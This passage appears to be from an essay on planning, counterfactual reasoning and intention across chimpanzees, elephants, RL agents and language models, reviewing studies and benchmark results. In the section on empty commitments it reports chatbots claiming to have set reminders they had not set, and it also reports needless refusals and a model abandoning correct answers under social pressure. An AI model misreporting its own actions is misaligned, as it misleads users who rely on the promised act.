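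In 2023, Engelmann and colleagues gave sixteen chimpanzees a task that required an easier movement. The chimpanzees could steady two platforms of food to stop a falling stone from tipping the food away. They held both platforms on 72% of trials when the stone fell through a forked tube, and on 49% when it fell through a single tube above one platform. The difference could mean that they prepared for both possibilities, but Redshaw and Suddendorf point out that the chimpanzees often held both platforms under a single tube, when they had no good reason to. Holding both therefore need not reflect any reasoning about possibilities. They suggest that the forked tube merely drew attention to both pieces of food, and a chimpanzee might want both pieces without thinking that the stone will hit one or the other.

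Children's success has simpler explanations too, such as matching one hand to each exit. Their failure is equally hard to interpret. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future* raises the possibility that young children have trouble preparing for several outcomes, whether or not the outcomes exclude each other. In another study, after three-year-olds had seen both strategies, they covered both exits about as often as four-year-olds.

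Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the tube to 12 elephants in Thailand. An elephant could cover both exits by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest under the other. Eight elephants did this at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did it regularly. She first managed it after 205 trials. When tested alone after that, she covered both exits on 46% of trials and got the food on 61.5%, compared with the 50% expected from covering only one exit.

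Nammei's slow progress looks more like trial and error than foresight. Ordinary learning from reward could have taught her the movement, especially as she already tended to curve her trunk. The other elephants' failure is also weak evidence. Even Nammei caught the food in the curve of her trunk less than half the time, and a few more pieces of apple matter little to an animal that may eat 250 kilograms of food a day. Elephants also switched sides less often as the trials went on. They may have realised that guessing was useless, or settled on the side that seemed to be rewarded more often.

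Success on the first trial would be more informative, because rewards could not yet have taught the animal to cover both exits. Hope and colleagues cite unpublished work in which four of 21 chimpanzees covered both exits on the first trial. If that result holds up, the difference between apes and four-year-olds is smaller than the early experiments suggested.

### Learning from actions not taken

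Some AI systems learn from rewards they did not receive. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced one such method, counterfactual regret minimisation, in 2007 for learning games with hidden information, such as poker. It updates every action the agent could have taken, whereas a basic model-free agent updates only the value of the action it took. Programs that used versions of the method beat top poker professionals in 2017 and 2019.

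For each decision point I and action a, the program keeps a running total of regret, R:

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I)

Here v(I, a) is the expected payoff of taking action a at that point, and v(I) is the expected payoff of the current policy there. The program weights both by the chance that the cards and the other players would bring the game to that point if the program tried to get there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this hypothetical attempt. The program then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random.

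In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. The program starts by choosing at random, and its opponent plays rock, then scissors.

| After round | Regret for rock | Regret for paper | Regret for scissors | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opponent plays rock) | 0 | 1 | −1 | Always paper |
| 2 (opponent plays scissors) | 2 | 1 | 0 | Rock 2/3, paper 1/3 |

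In the second round the program plays paper and loses a point. Rock would have won a point, so the program's regret for not playing rock rises by 1 − (−1) = 2. If both players learn this way for many rounds, each player's average policy over those rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

The program has the rules of the game, so it can calculate what each action would earn against a given opponent. This is a question of intervention, so the method doesn't need counterfactual inference in Pearl's sense, despite its name. Some versions replay the same deal of cards with different moves, but the program dealt the cards itself and has no hidden facts to infer. Its "regret" is a running total that improves future play and doesn't require the emotion that Camille's patients lacked.

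### Testing language models

Vashishtha and colleagues designed a test that does require abduction. It uses short computer programs that contain a hidden number. In one, the hidden number r is between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program returned −6 for x = 10. To say what it would have returned for x = 20, a model must first work out that r was 4. With r = 4, the answer is 24. Running the program again with a new r could produce any of seven results, from 22 to 160. The researchers turn the problem into a question of intervention by revealing r.

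In October 2025 they reported that the accuracy of strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet fell by 25–40% when r was hidden. On programs with loops, o4-mini still gave exactly the right set of answers 74% of the time, Claude 47% and GPT-4o 4%. When models failed, they had often tried every possible value, assumed one arbitrarily, or got lost in unnecessary cases.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, compared the three levels using 4,145 short passages, each with one multiple-choice question per level. Their version of the lowest level asks for a cause or effect described in the passage. These are the results from April 2026 for models that saw no worked examples:

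| | Finding causes | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The models did much worse than people on counterfactuals, but difficulty with abduction may not be the reason, because the passages usually state the relevant facts and leave less to infer than the programs with hidden numbers. About half of the counterfactual errors by a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, were answers the passage did not support. The models may have relied on general knowledge when they should have kept to the text.

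*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that allows a third answer, besides valid and invalid, for counterfactuals that the evidence can't settle. For example, Michael Jordan won six basketball championships with Chicago, but it doesn't follow that Portland would have won six if it had signed him. GPT-5.2 classified 59.5% of 200 counterfactual cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 56% correctly, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 71.5%. GPT-5.2 often labelled cases undecided when the benchmark's answer was valid or invalid, while the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 invented causes in 34% of cases. Deciding how much would have stayed the same in a different history is partly a matter of judgement, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

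Geng and colleagues also looked for "rung collapse", in which a model uses an association to answer a question about an intervention or a counterfactual. On 1,360 intervention questions, GPT-5.2 did this 3.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 17.3%. Social pressure was a bigger problem for some models. On another set of intervention questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after it faced disagreement, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. A model that gives a wrong final answer may therefore have reasoned correctly before yielding to pressure.

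Another method checks whether a model can undo a change it has made. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, alter it and answer again, then reverse the alteration and answer a third time. The first and third answers should match. In February 2026 they tested six small open models, which typically failed because they did not reverse the change correctly. More accurate models were not always more consistent. Matching answers can be misleading, because a model rewarded for consistency may learn to repeat its first answer. The questions don't generally involve hidden facts about a past event, so the method tests intervention more than hindsight.

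GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in these counterfactual tests. In August 2026 Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave them 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. Another language model graded the answers for sound causal links and coverage of the important points, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. The most common fault was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. None of the five studies includes GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than earlier models on unfamiliar games, so the scores in these studies probably understate what the strongest models can now do.

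Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to teach counterfactual reasoning to small models. They trained one set to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning and rewarded another for exactly correct answers. They trained both sets only on short programs with simple conditions. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 7 billion weights then gave exactly the right answers.

| Training | Short programs | Longer programs | Several hidden numbers | Loops |
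|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Imitation | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Reward | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

Reward training helped more than imitation on every kind of program, and it also helped on maths problems written in ordinary language, where imitation did not. The rewarded models also more reliably inferred the hidden number before changing the input, although nobody had shown them how. On programs with loops, they still failed more than nine times out of ten, largely because of mistakes in the calculations after that inference.

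## Intention as commitment to a future course of action

A person can work out three ways of getting to Lisbon next month, and judge that last year's trip would have gone better by train, without having decided to go. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, distinguish plans an agent merely knows about, like recipes in a cookbook, from plans the agent has adopted. Only an adopted plan contains future-directed intentions. Such an intention is a commitment to act later, and it shapes further reasoning until the agent carries it out or drops it.

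A system can plan without intending anything, in the sense of committing to a future course of action. AlphaZero compares many continuations before it makes a move, but it searches again before the next one and is not bound to follow the continuation it rated best earlier.

### Bratman's planning theory

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) gave the best-known account of these commitments, which treats intentions as elements of larger, partial plans. He gives two reasons why people commit themselves in advance instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action, and people need to coordinate their activities with each other and with those of other people.

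Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it doesn't yet include a means of getting to the airport, which the traveller has to find before it is time to leave. A plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules out taking an afternoon limousine, so the traveller compares the speed, convenience and cost of the remaining options, a taxi and a bus.

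A traveller's desires and beliefs settle the choice between a taxi and a bus, but earlier intentions determine which options the traveller compares. Intentions also have to be consistent with each other, but desires don't. Someone can want to spend the same afternoon in two places, but can't sensibly intend to.

The last feature is stability. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. They might prefer the concert if they compared the two, but comparing them takes time and changing the plan may upset other arrangements, so the trouble of reconsidering can outweigh the benefit of a better evening. People can't deliberate every time about whether to deliberate, so they mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention even if one would reasonably have dropped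 it after reconsidering.

### Two equally good bookshops

An intention is more than the strongest desire at the time, because a person can settle on one of two options without wanting it more. In Bratman's example, a driver can stop at either of two equally attractive bookshops on the way home, but not at both. After settling on the first, the driver moves into the left lane, arranges to meet a friend there and stops wondering about parking at the second shop. The driver may still think the second shop is just as good.

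According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers of action now widely accept that intentions don't reduce to desires and beliefs. But *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2012) defends the reduction. On this account, an intention is a desire that meets two conditions. First, the person believes that a certain situation will arise and that a certain act in it would help satisfy the desire. Second, if the person came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would start the act without further reasoning.

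This account can partly handle the bookshop case. Before the driver decides, reaching the junction would prompt more thought, and afterwards it prompts a left turn. But the decision changes how the desire is connected to action without changing how strong it is. So even if every intention is a kind of desire, being committed is different from having the strongest desire.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, turned this idea into formal logic for artificial agents. They define commitment by the conditions for giving up a goal. An agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal has been achieved, is impossible, or is no longer relevant. The driver would drop the plan after buying the book, on learning that the shop had closed, or if a friend gave them a copy. Hearing that the other shop has slightly better coffee would not be enough. The agent also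 checks whether its attempts succeed and tries again if they fail.

Bratman and colleagues had already described how to build such an agent. In their design, a filter discards options that clash with adopted plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. A second mechanism lets an incompatible option through if it signals a serious problem or opportunity. The designer has to set this mechanism's sensitivity carefully, because an agent that reconsiders constantly gains nothing from having plans, and one that reconsiders too rarely carries on when it should stop. A machine built this way would have commitments that function as Bratman describes, but only because engineers had built them in.

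### Does reinforcement learning undermine Bratman?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference paper, uses RL to attack two of Bratman's claims. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. The second is that it turns the agent's attention from ends to means, as when the traveller decides to fly home and then thinks about the airport. The paper argues as follows:

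1. In tasks with several stages, people's first choices reflect both the rewards available later and the chances of reaching them.
2. The best explanation is that people plan by simulating sequences of actions in a model of the environment.
3. Such a simulation works out the value of an end from the steps that lead to it, so the agent selects ends and means together.
4. Simulating and comparing outcomes is already deliberation, so an intention can at best form during planning and can't come before it.

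The third step is right about many decisions. Whether a weekend away is worth having depends partly on how long the journey takes, and people often think about the journey before they decide to go. Bratman can accept this, because he claims only that people can settle on an end while leaving some of the means open, and then have a narrower question to answer.

He would probably reply that people, in his words, "are not frictionless deliberators". With eight choices of five options each, simulating every combination would mean going through hundreds of thousands of sequences. Someone who settles each choice before considering the next compares only 8 × 5 = 40 options. They may miss the best combination, but they can finish before the plane leaves. The multi-stage tasks in the paper are poor evidence against this reply, because people have little reason to settle anything in advance when a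 task involves only two quick choices.

The two accounts are also more compatible than the paper suggests. The traveller could compare the taxi with the bus by simulating both, while the intention to fly home explains why the traveller simulates only journeys to the airport. Part of the dispute is about the word "planning", which the paper uses for any simulation of future decisions and Bratman uses mainly for filling in and acting on plans already adopted.

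### Keeping to a decision

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* argues that RL theories leave out persistence. In these theories, every decision concerns the next act, and an agent continues a long project because the rewards and its map of them stay the same. The paper's example is an unpleasant task that someone must finish before Friday and can put off each day, though the risk of missing the deadline keeps rising. People can decide to do such a task early in the week and then do it.

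To see why this is a problem, suppose the task feels like a burden of 10 on the day itself but only 6 when it is still in the future, and each day's delay adds an expected loss of 3.

| Day of deciding | Cost of acting on Monday | Cost of acting on Tuesday | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Monday |
| Monday | 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Tuesday |

On Tuesday, the same calculation favours waiting until Wednesday. Someone who decides again each day will put the task off until Thursday, while someone who keeps to Sunday's decision will do it on Monday.

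The paper considers three explanations based on RL. The task may not have been burdensome after all, since the person chose to do it. The person may have calculated the rising risk and adopted a general policy of acting early, or may have simulated the early action and linked its steps into a single chunk. The paper finds all three unsatisfactory and concludes that people need a form of memory that preserves a commitment, as well as memory for facts and past events.

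The first reply does seem to explain the temptation away. The second is better than the paper allows, because a policy that stops the person from recalculating on Monday has the same function as an intention. RL could then describe commitment, but only if it included something that resists a new comparison of values.

The example also depends on drawbacks that seem worse as they get closer. An RL agent with a constant discount factor ranks Monday and Tuesday the same way on both days unless it learns something new, so it doesn't face this temptation and has less need of intentions than people do. It would still benefit from them if its deliberation took time.

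### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, which are policies that RL can use to describe extended courses of action. An option specifies the situations in which it can start, what to do while it is running and when it ends. "Get a drink", for example, might start in the kitchen, guide the arm towards a glass and end when the agent is holding it. A planner can then simulate getting a drink as one step and ignore the angles of the arm. The critics of Bratman use options to argue that a simulation can cover ends and means at several levels of detail.

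An agent that runs an option to its end persists in a course of action, but an option differs from an intention in two important ways. It already contains a rule for every situation that may arise while it runs, so it leaves the agent no further problem to solve. It also doesn't rule out later options that would conflict with it. An agent could choose an option that spends all its money and then one that requires a bus fare.

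Options also differ from intentions in why they persist. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* shows that an agent can improve its results just by changing when options end, for instance by dropping an option as soon as another has a higher value. If the agent already has both values, comparing them takes almost no computation, so it has no reason to persist with the worse option. Bratman's argument for stable intentions, by contrast, assumes that reconsidering takes substantial time and effort. Options could form part of an agent with intentions, but the agent would also need a way to check them against its other plans and to decide when a comparison is worth making.

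### What an agent acts for

"Intention" can also refer to the purpose of an act, as when someone waters plants with the intention of making them grow. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of intention for machines and distinguishes it from an intention for the future. In the simplest form of the paper's test, an observer imagines that a different action would also bring about a certain outcome. If this would make the other action just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome.

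Philosophers often use the example of two bombers to discuss intended and foreseen effects. Both attack a weapons factory, knowing that people living nearby will die. The terror bomber wants the deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender, while the strategic bomber wants to destroy the factory. Suppose each assigns a value of 10 to victory, −1 to the danger of the flight and −2 to the deaths. The table shows the value of bombing and of holding fire under different guarantees.

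| | Bombs | Holds fire | Holds fire, but the deaths happen anyway | Holds fire, but the factory is destroyed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Strategic bomber | 7 | 0 | −2 | 10 |

If the deaths were going to happen anyway, the terror bomber would do better not to bomb, so the terror bomber intends them. The strategic bomber would still have to destroy the factory, so for this bomber the deaths are only a foreseen side effect.

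An agent may have several reasons, none of which is enough alone, so Ward and colleagues extend the test to sets of outcomes. The extended test could count side effects as intended. If the deaths and the factory's destruction were both guaranteed, the strategic bomber would value holding fire at 8, more than bombing, so the two outcomes together pass the test. The definition excludes the deaths by requiring the smallest set that passes, and the factory's destruction passes by itself.

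Bratman's account separates the bombers in another way. The terror bomber must work out how to make sure that people die, and must reject any plan that would prompt them to evacuate. The strategic bomber can accept such a plan. Ward's test also distinguishes the two, but an agent could pass it in a single act without being committed to anything afterwards.

### Testing machines for purposes

Ward's test requires knowing what an agent values and believes, which is difficult with a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right, past obstacles, to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front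 of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was close, which suggests that it acted to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

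The same method can give badly wrong results. GPT-4 translated explosive-making instructions from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if an agent responds in the best possible way to every change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. GPT-4 only approximately meets these conditions. The test is also very inclusive. On a loose reading, a thermostat would pass because it stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed.

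### Fast, unplanned intention

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have intentions without planning. Some psychologists divide thought into System 1, which is fast and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Ashton and Franklin compare model-free agents to System 1 because these agents simply look up an action for each situation. They warn that the comparison alone gives their argument no scientific support, because psychologists disagree about whether there are really two systems.

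Ashton and Franklin's main argument uses a legal definition by R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Planning is not one of these conditions. People also act intentionally out of habit, as when a driver changes gear without thinking about it. Ashton and Franklin see practical value in this view because some offences, such as fraud, depend on intent. A court that refused to recognise intent in an algorithm couldn't apply those laws to it.

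Intention doesn't require planning on each occasion, but a simple model-free agent fails Duff's third condition. In the spoiled food example, such an agent kept going left even after it had learned elsewhere that the food was bad, so it can hardly have been going left because it believed that left led to food.

The comparison with habit is also incomplete. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely, holds that a habitual act is intentional only if the person had a relevant conscious intention at some point. A driver who changes gear out of habit once learned to do so on purpose, but a model-free agent may never have had such an intention. A network trained by model-free methods may still do more than store values. The Sokoban agent, for example, represents routes and acts on them. A court would therefore need to know how the trained system works, not just how engineers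 trained it.

### Coding agents and their plans

Language models can now work for hours as agents, using code editors, web browsers and files. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think this strengthens the case for attributing intentions to the models. A coding agent divides a large task into parts, often writes its plan as a list, follows the list, tests the results and tries something else when a step fails. On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if they best explain its behaviour. An interpretationist could say that the agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's request and an intention to follow its current plan.

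This behaviour fits several parts of Bratman's account. The list is partial, each item poses a problem of means, and the agent returns to it as the work proceeds. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless raise four difficulties:

- The user sets the goal, so the agent's supposed desires may only reflect its instructions.
- Many agents start each session without any memory of earlier ones.
- Training, system instructions and users' requests all influence behaviour, and they may not add up to a coherent set of goals.
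- Small changes in wording can change what a model does.

The first difficulty gives little reason to deny intention. An employee can be fully committed to finishing an assignment from a manager, and Bratman's account concerns what an intention does, not where it came from. The lack of memory limits how long an intention could last, but a job that takes an afternoon only requires a commitment that lasts until it is done.

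Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, and they suggest two replies but leave the question open. Each session might involve a different agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the varied behaviour. The second reply is hard to test because it can explain almost any behaviour. The first is more plausible for a long task, but it requires stability within the session. Arghal and colleagues provide some evidence of such stability, as they found that a model performed about equally well in a maze when they rotated or reflected it.

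An agent's written list of steps could describe its work without controlling it. Researchers could check by changing an item halfway through and seeing whether the agent's later work changed. They could also offer the agent a slightly better method late in the job. An agent with stable intentions should usually ignore a small improvement if switching would take a lot of work, but switch if the original method became impossible.

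The philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that there is a simple yes-or-no answer to whether language models have intentions. In the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the intention leads the person to change the world to match it. Williams thinks that intentions have several features, including this directive role, planning and commitment, and that a system can have some of them without others. He finds that current language models have states that resemble intentions in some respects but not others. On this view, when a model internally plans a rhyme, the plan could be intention-like because the planned word guides the words before it, even if the model has no commitment that lasts beyond the line.

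### When a model settles on a move

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on an action. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, the model Arghal and colleagues had tested, a similar maze with a key and a locked door. They cut off its written reasoning at 98,310 points in 1,276 decisions, each time making it choose a direction immediately. They defined commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move stayed the same.

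The model changed its preferred move six times on average before it settled. In the median case, it settled 49% of the way through its reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model stated its choice in writing. Its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens.

This definition is weaker than Bratman's. Any finite series of preferences has a last change, so every decision has a commitment point, whether or not the model would have resisted a new option. In a further experiment, the researchers tested resistance more directly by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which the second choice was not the move the model eventually made.

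| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Switched to the second choice |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The model became more resistant as its preference grew stronger, but one sentence could usually overturn even a very strong preference, which doesn't look like a firm commitment. However, the model may have treated the sentence as a conclusion of its own reasoning, and someone who has just concluded that another route is correct ought to reconsider.

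The experiment can't show whether the model was committed to a longer course of action, because before each move it received the current maze but no record of its earlier moves or reasoning. Even if the model had decided to fetch the key and then go to the door, it had no way to carry that decision over to the next step. A coding agent that can read its to-do list at every step would be a better subject.

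### Promises without the means to keep them

A commitment to act tomorrow needs something that will still exist then and can bring about the act. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that lack this, and they call a promise empty if nothing in the system could carry it out. For example, a chatbot that promises to send a reminder the next morning may not run again until the user writes to it.

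One study collected 293 requests, such as reminding someone to pay the rent or remembering an allergy for the next conversation, and gave them to four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

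Without tools or any information about their limits, the open models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made an empty promise, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they had not, such as setting a reminder. With a scheduler, the failure rate fell to 14.8%. Some of the remaining failures were promises the models could have kept. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the models failed to use the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it.

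OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, mostly because its responses stated what it couldn't do. With a scheduler, it failed to make the necessary call for 1.2% of such promises. The same model judged all the responses, including its own. Human annotators checked a sample of the open models' responses and found that the model had labelled too many as failures. After correcting for this, Tang and colleagues still put the open models' failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more, so empty promises were common.

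The researchers tried three remedies. The table shows the change in failures, in percentage points, and the change in how often the models refused requests they could have met.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model what it can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructing it to use a tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
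| Checking replies and rewriting the failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling the models about their limits made them promise less, but it didn't lead them to use the scheduler. Rewriting worked best, though it only removed the unsupported promise and didn't set the reminder.

When a chatbot with no tools or lasting memory promises to remind a user of something the next morning, the promise can't express an intention that lasts until then, because no state survives that could prompt an attempt. The promise resembles a sincere mistake in one respect, since people also promise things they wrongly believe they can do. But a person who promises a reminder usually remembers the promise for a while and can try to keep it.

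A scheduler changes this because a reminder set by the model stores the commitment outside the network, much as a diary stores a person's appointment, and produces the act when the time comes. This covers only part of Bratman's account, since a reminder for nine o'clock doesn't stop the system from accepting a conflicting task at the same hour unless something checks the two against each other. Tang and colleagues tested single requests and checked only that the model had called a suitable tool, so they would have counted a reminder set for the wrong day as a promise kept.

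## What planning adds to agency and moral status

The argument's fourth premise is that guidance by representations of possible futures is a difference in kind that matters for agency. The Sokoban network is also guided this way, so such guidance does not separate people from every system trained by reward. It might still separate agents from everything else. In that case, a network that plans its routes could be an agent, but a program that only looks up stored values could not.

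### Learning what an act makes possible

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets a lower bar for agency, which a program with stored values can meet. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that planning with a model allows a system to act for reasons. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. The instrumental value of an output is what it contributes to later success.
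2. In RL, each output affects the next input, and the system learns to favour outputs that lead to more reward over a whole series of steps.
3. Systems trained by RL are therefore agents, at least in a minimal sense.
4. A system acts for reasons if it represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them.
5. A system that searches forward through a model represents where its actions lead and how good those outcomes are, and chooses accordingly.
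6. Such a system therefore acts for reasons.

The first step modifies a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever it sees one, and because the pellets taste good, that state comes to trigger pecking. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because learning connected the state to the behaviour. Butlin objects that an image classifier would then be an agent too. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" when its network entered a state that goes with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

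AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, which differs from RL in two ways. The classifier gets the correct label after each picture, whereas a reward shows only how well a system did. The classifier's answer also has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to mislabel one picture to get an easier one afterwards. But an RL agent can learn to give up a small reward now to reach a state that offers more.

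Text prediction resembles supervised learning in both respects, so Butlin concludes that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. Looking ahead would not make it an agent, since a model that writes "an" because "accountant" is likely to follow is only improving its guess at the next word. Reward training removes this obstacle to agency because the model then continues from its own words. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Butlin has since proposed an account under which many language-model agents arguably qualify, particularly those with memory or with training on human preferences.

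On this account, planning is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Simple model-free learning is enough to make a system an agent. A program that searches a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent, however far ahead it plans, because it has learned nothing.

The account also makes agency depend on a system's history. On this view, a network trained by reward remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, but a second network trained by supervised learning to copy it is not an agent, even if it always does the same thing. Butlin defends this by arguing that neither AlexNet nor a simple game-playing agent does much reasoning when it chooses, so only their histories can explain why the game-playing agent seems to pursue a goal and AlexNet doesn't. That is a good reason to consult a system's history to explain its behavior. The history is less helpful for predicting what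 the system will do next, since the original and a perfect copy would do the same thing.

### Do planners act for reasons?

The sixth step is more controversial. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2024) replies that searching through a model is only goal-directed control, the ability that devaluation experiments test in rats. Many philosophers also require that a reason be a reason for the agent, who can call it to mind and accept or reject it.

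Without a requirement like this, too much would count as acting for reasons. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain may predict the results of several arm movements and select one. The person can't reflect on these calculations, and it would be odd to say they had a reason for bending the elbow at one angle rather than another. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can think about its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is necessary.

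Part of the dispute is about what reasons are. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, argues that all reasons are facts, against the rival view that they are mental states. If Alvarez is right, someone's reason for taking an umbrella is the rain, not their belief that it is raining. A child with no concept of a reason could then still act for one, for example by running from a dog because it is growling. This makes Butlin's fourth step more plausible. The elbow example remains a problem, though, because the brain's calculations also respond to facts.

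If acting for a reason required reflection, a toddler who fetches a stool to reach a biscuit would have no reason for fetching it, which is implausible. A less demanding requirement would be that the goal belongs to the whole agent, as the goal of getting the biscuit belongs to the toddler, and not just to a process inside it. Planning, unlike model-free learning, lets a system choose an act because of where the act leads, but it doesn't enable the system to evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing.

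### Counterfactual models or five dimensions

Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *Agency as a functional kind* that the essential property of an agent is something close to planning: the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. Davoody Beni calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning roughly that it explains the other features agents share, much as water's molecular structure explains many of its properties.

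What the definition requires of an agent depends heavily on how "counterfactual" is read. In Pearl's strict sense, the agent would need hindsight about a particular occasion, which a planner can do without. But Davoody Beni intends the definition to be inclusive and to cover artificial agents, so a looser reading fits better, in which the agent would need to model what would happen if it did one thing or another. Every planner can do that, though an agent might have such a model and rarely use it to choose actions.

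Dung rejects the idea of a single essential property and rates systems on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** In its minimal form, a system keeps seeking out certain states despite disturbances. In its higher form, it is capable of goal-directed action and not only of habit.
- **Autonomy:** The system starts acting without a prompt, and learns much of what it knows for itself.
- **Efficacy:** The system affects the world without a person carrying out its suggestions.
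- **Planning:** The system takes account of what its acts make possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- **Intentionality:** The system acts for reasons in the demanding sense. (This use of the word differs from Brentano's.)

Dung uses "planning" more broadly than most psychologists do. Dung counts any system that has learned to give up a reward now for a larger one later as planning to a minimal degree, even if it never forms a course of action. This makes planning a matter of degree partly by definition, because the lowest degree includes agents that choose by stored values.

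### Four test cases

The table applies the three accounts to a thermostat, a rat that presses a lever out of habit, a chess program with hand-written rules for searching and scoring positions, and a language-model agent trained partly by reward. Most of these verdicts follow from the definitions, but the philosophers have not stated them.

| | Butlin | Davoody Beni | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Not an agent | Minimal goal-directedness at most, no planning |
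| Overtrained rat | An agent, but doesn't press for a reason | An agent, but doesn't use its model when it presses | High autonomy and efficacy, but the press is habitual |
| Chess program | Not an agent | An agent | Goal-directed, but no credit for planning |
| Language-model agent | An agent | An agent if it models outcomes | Depends on its tools, memory and independence |

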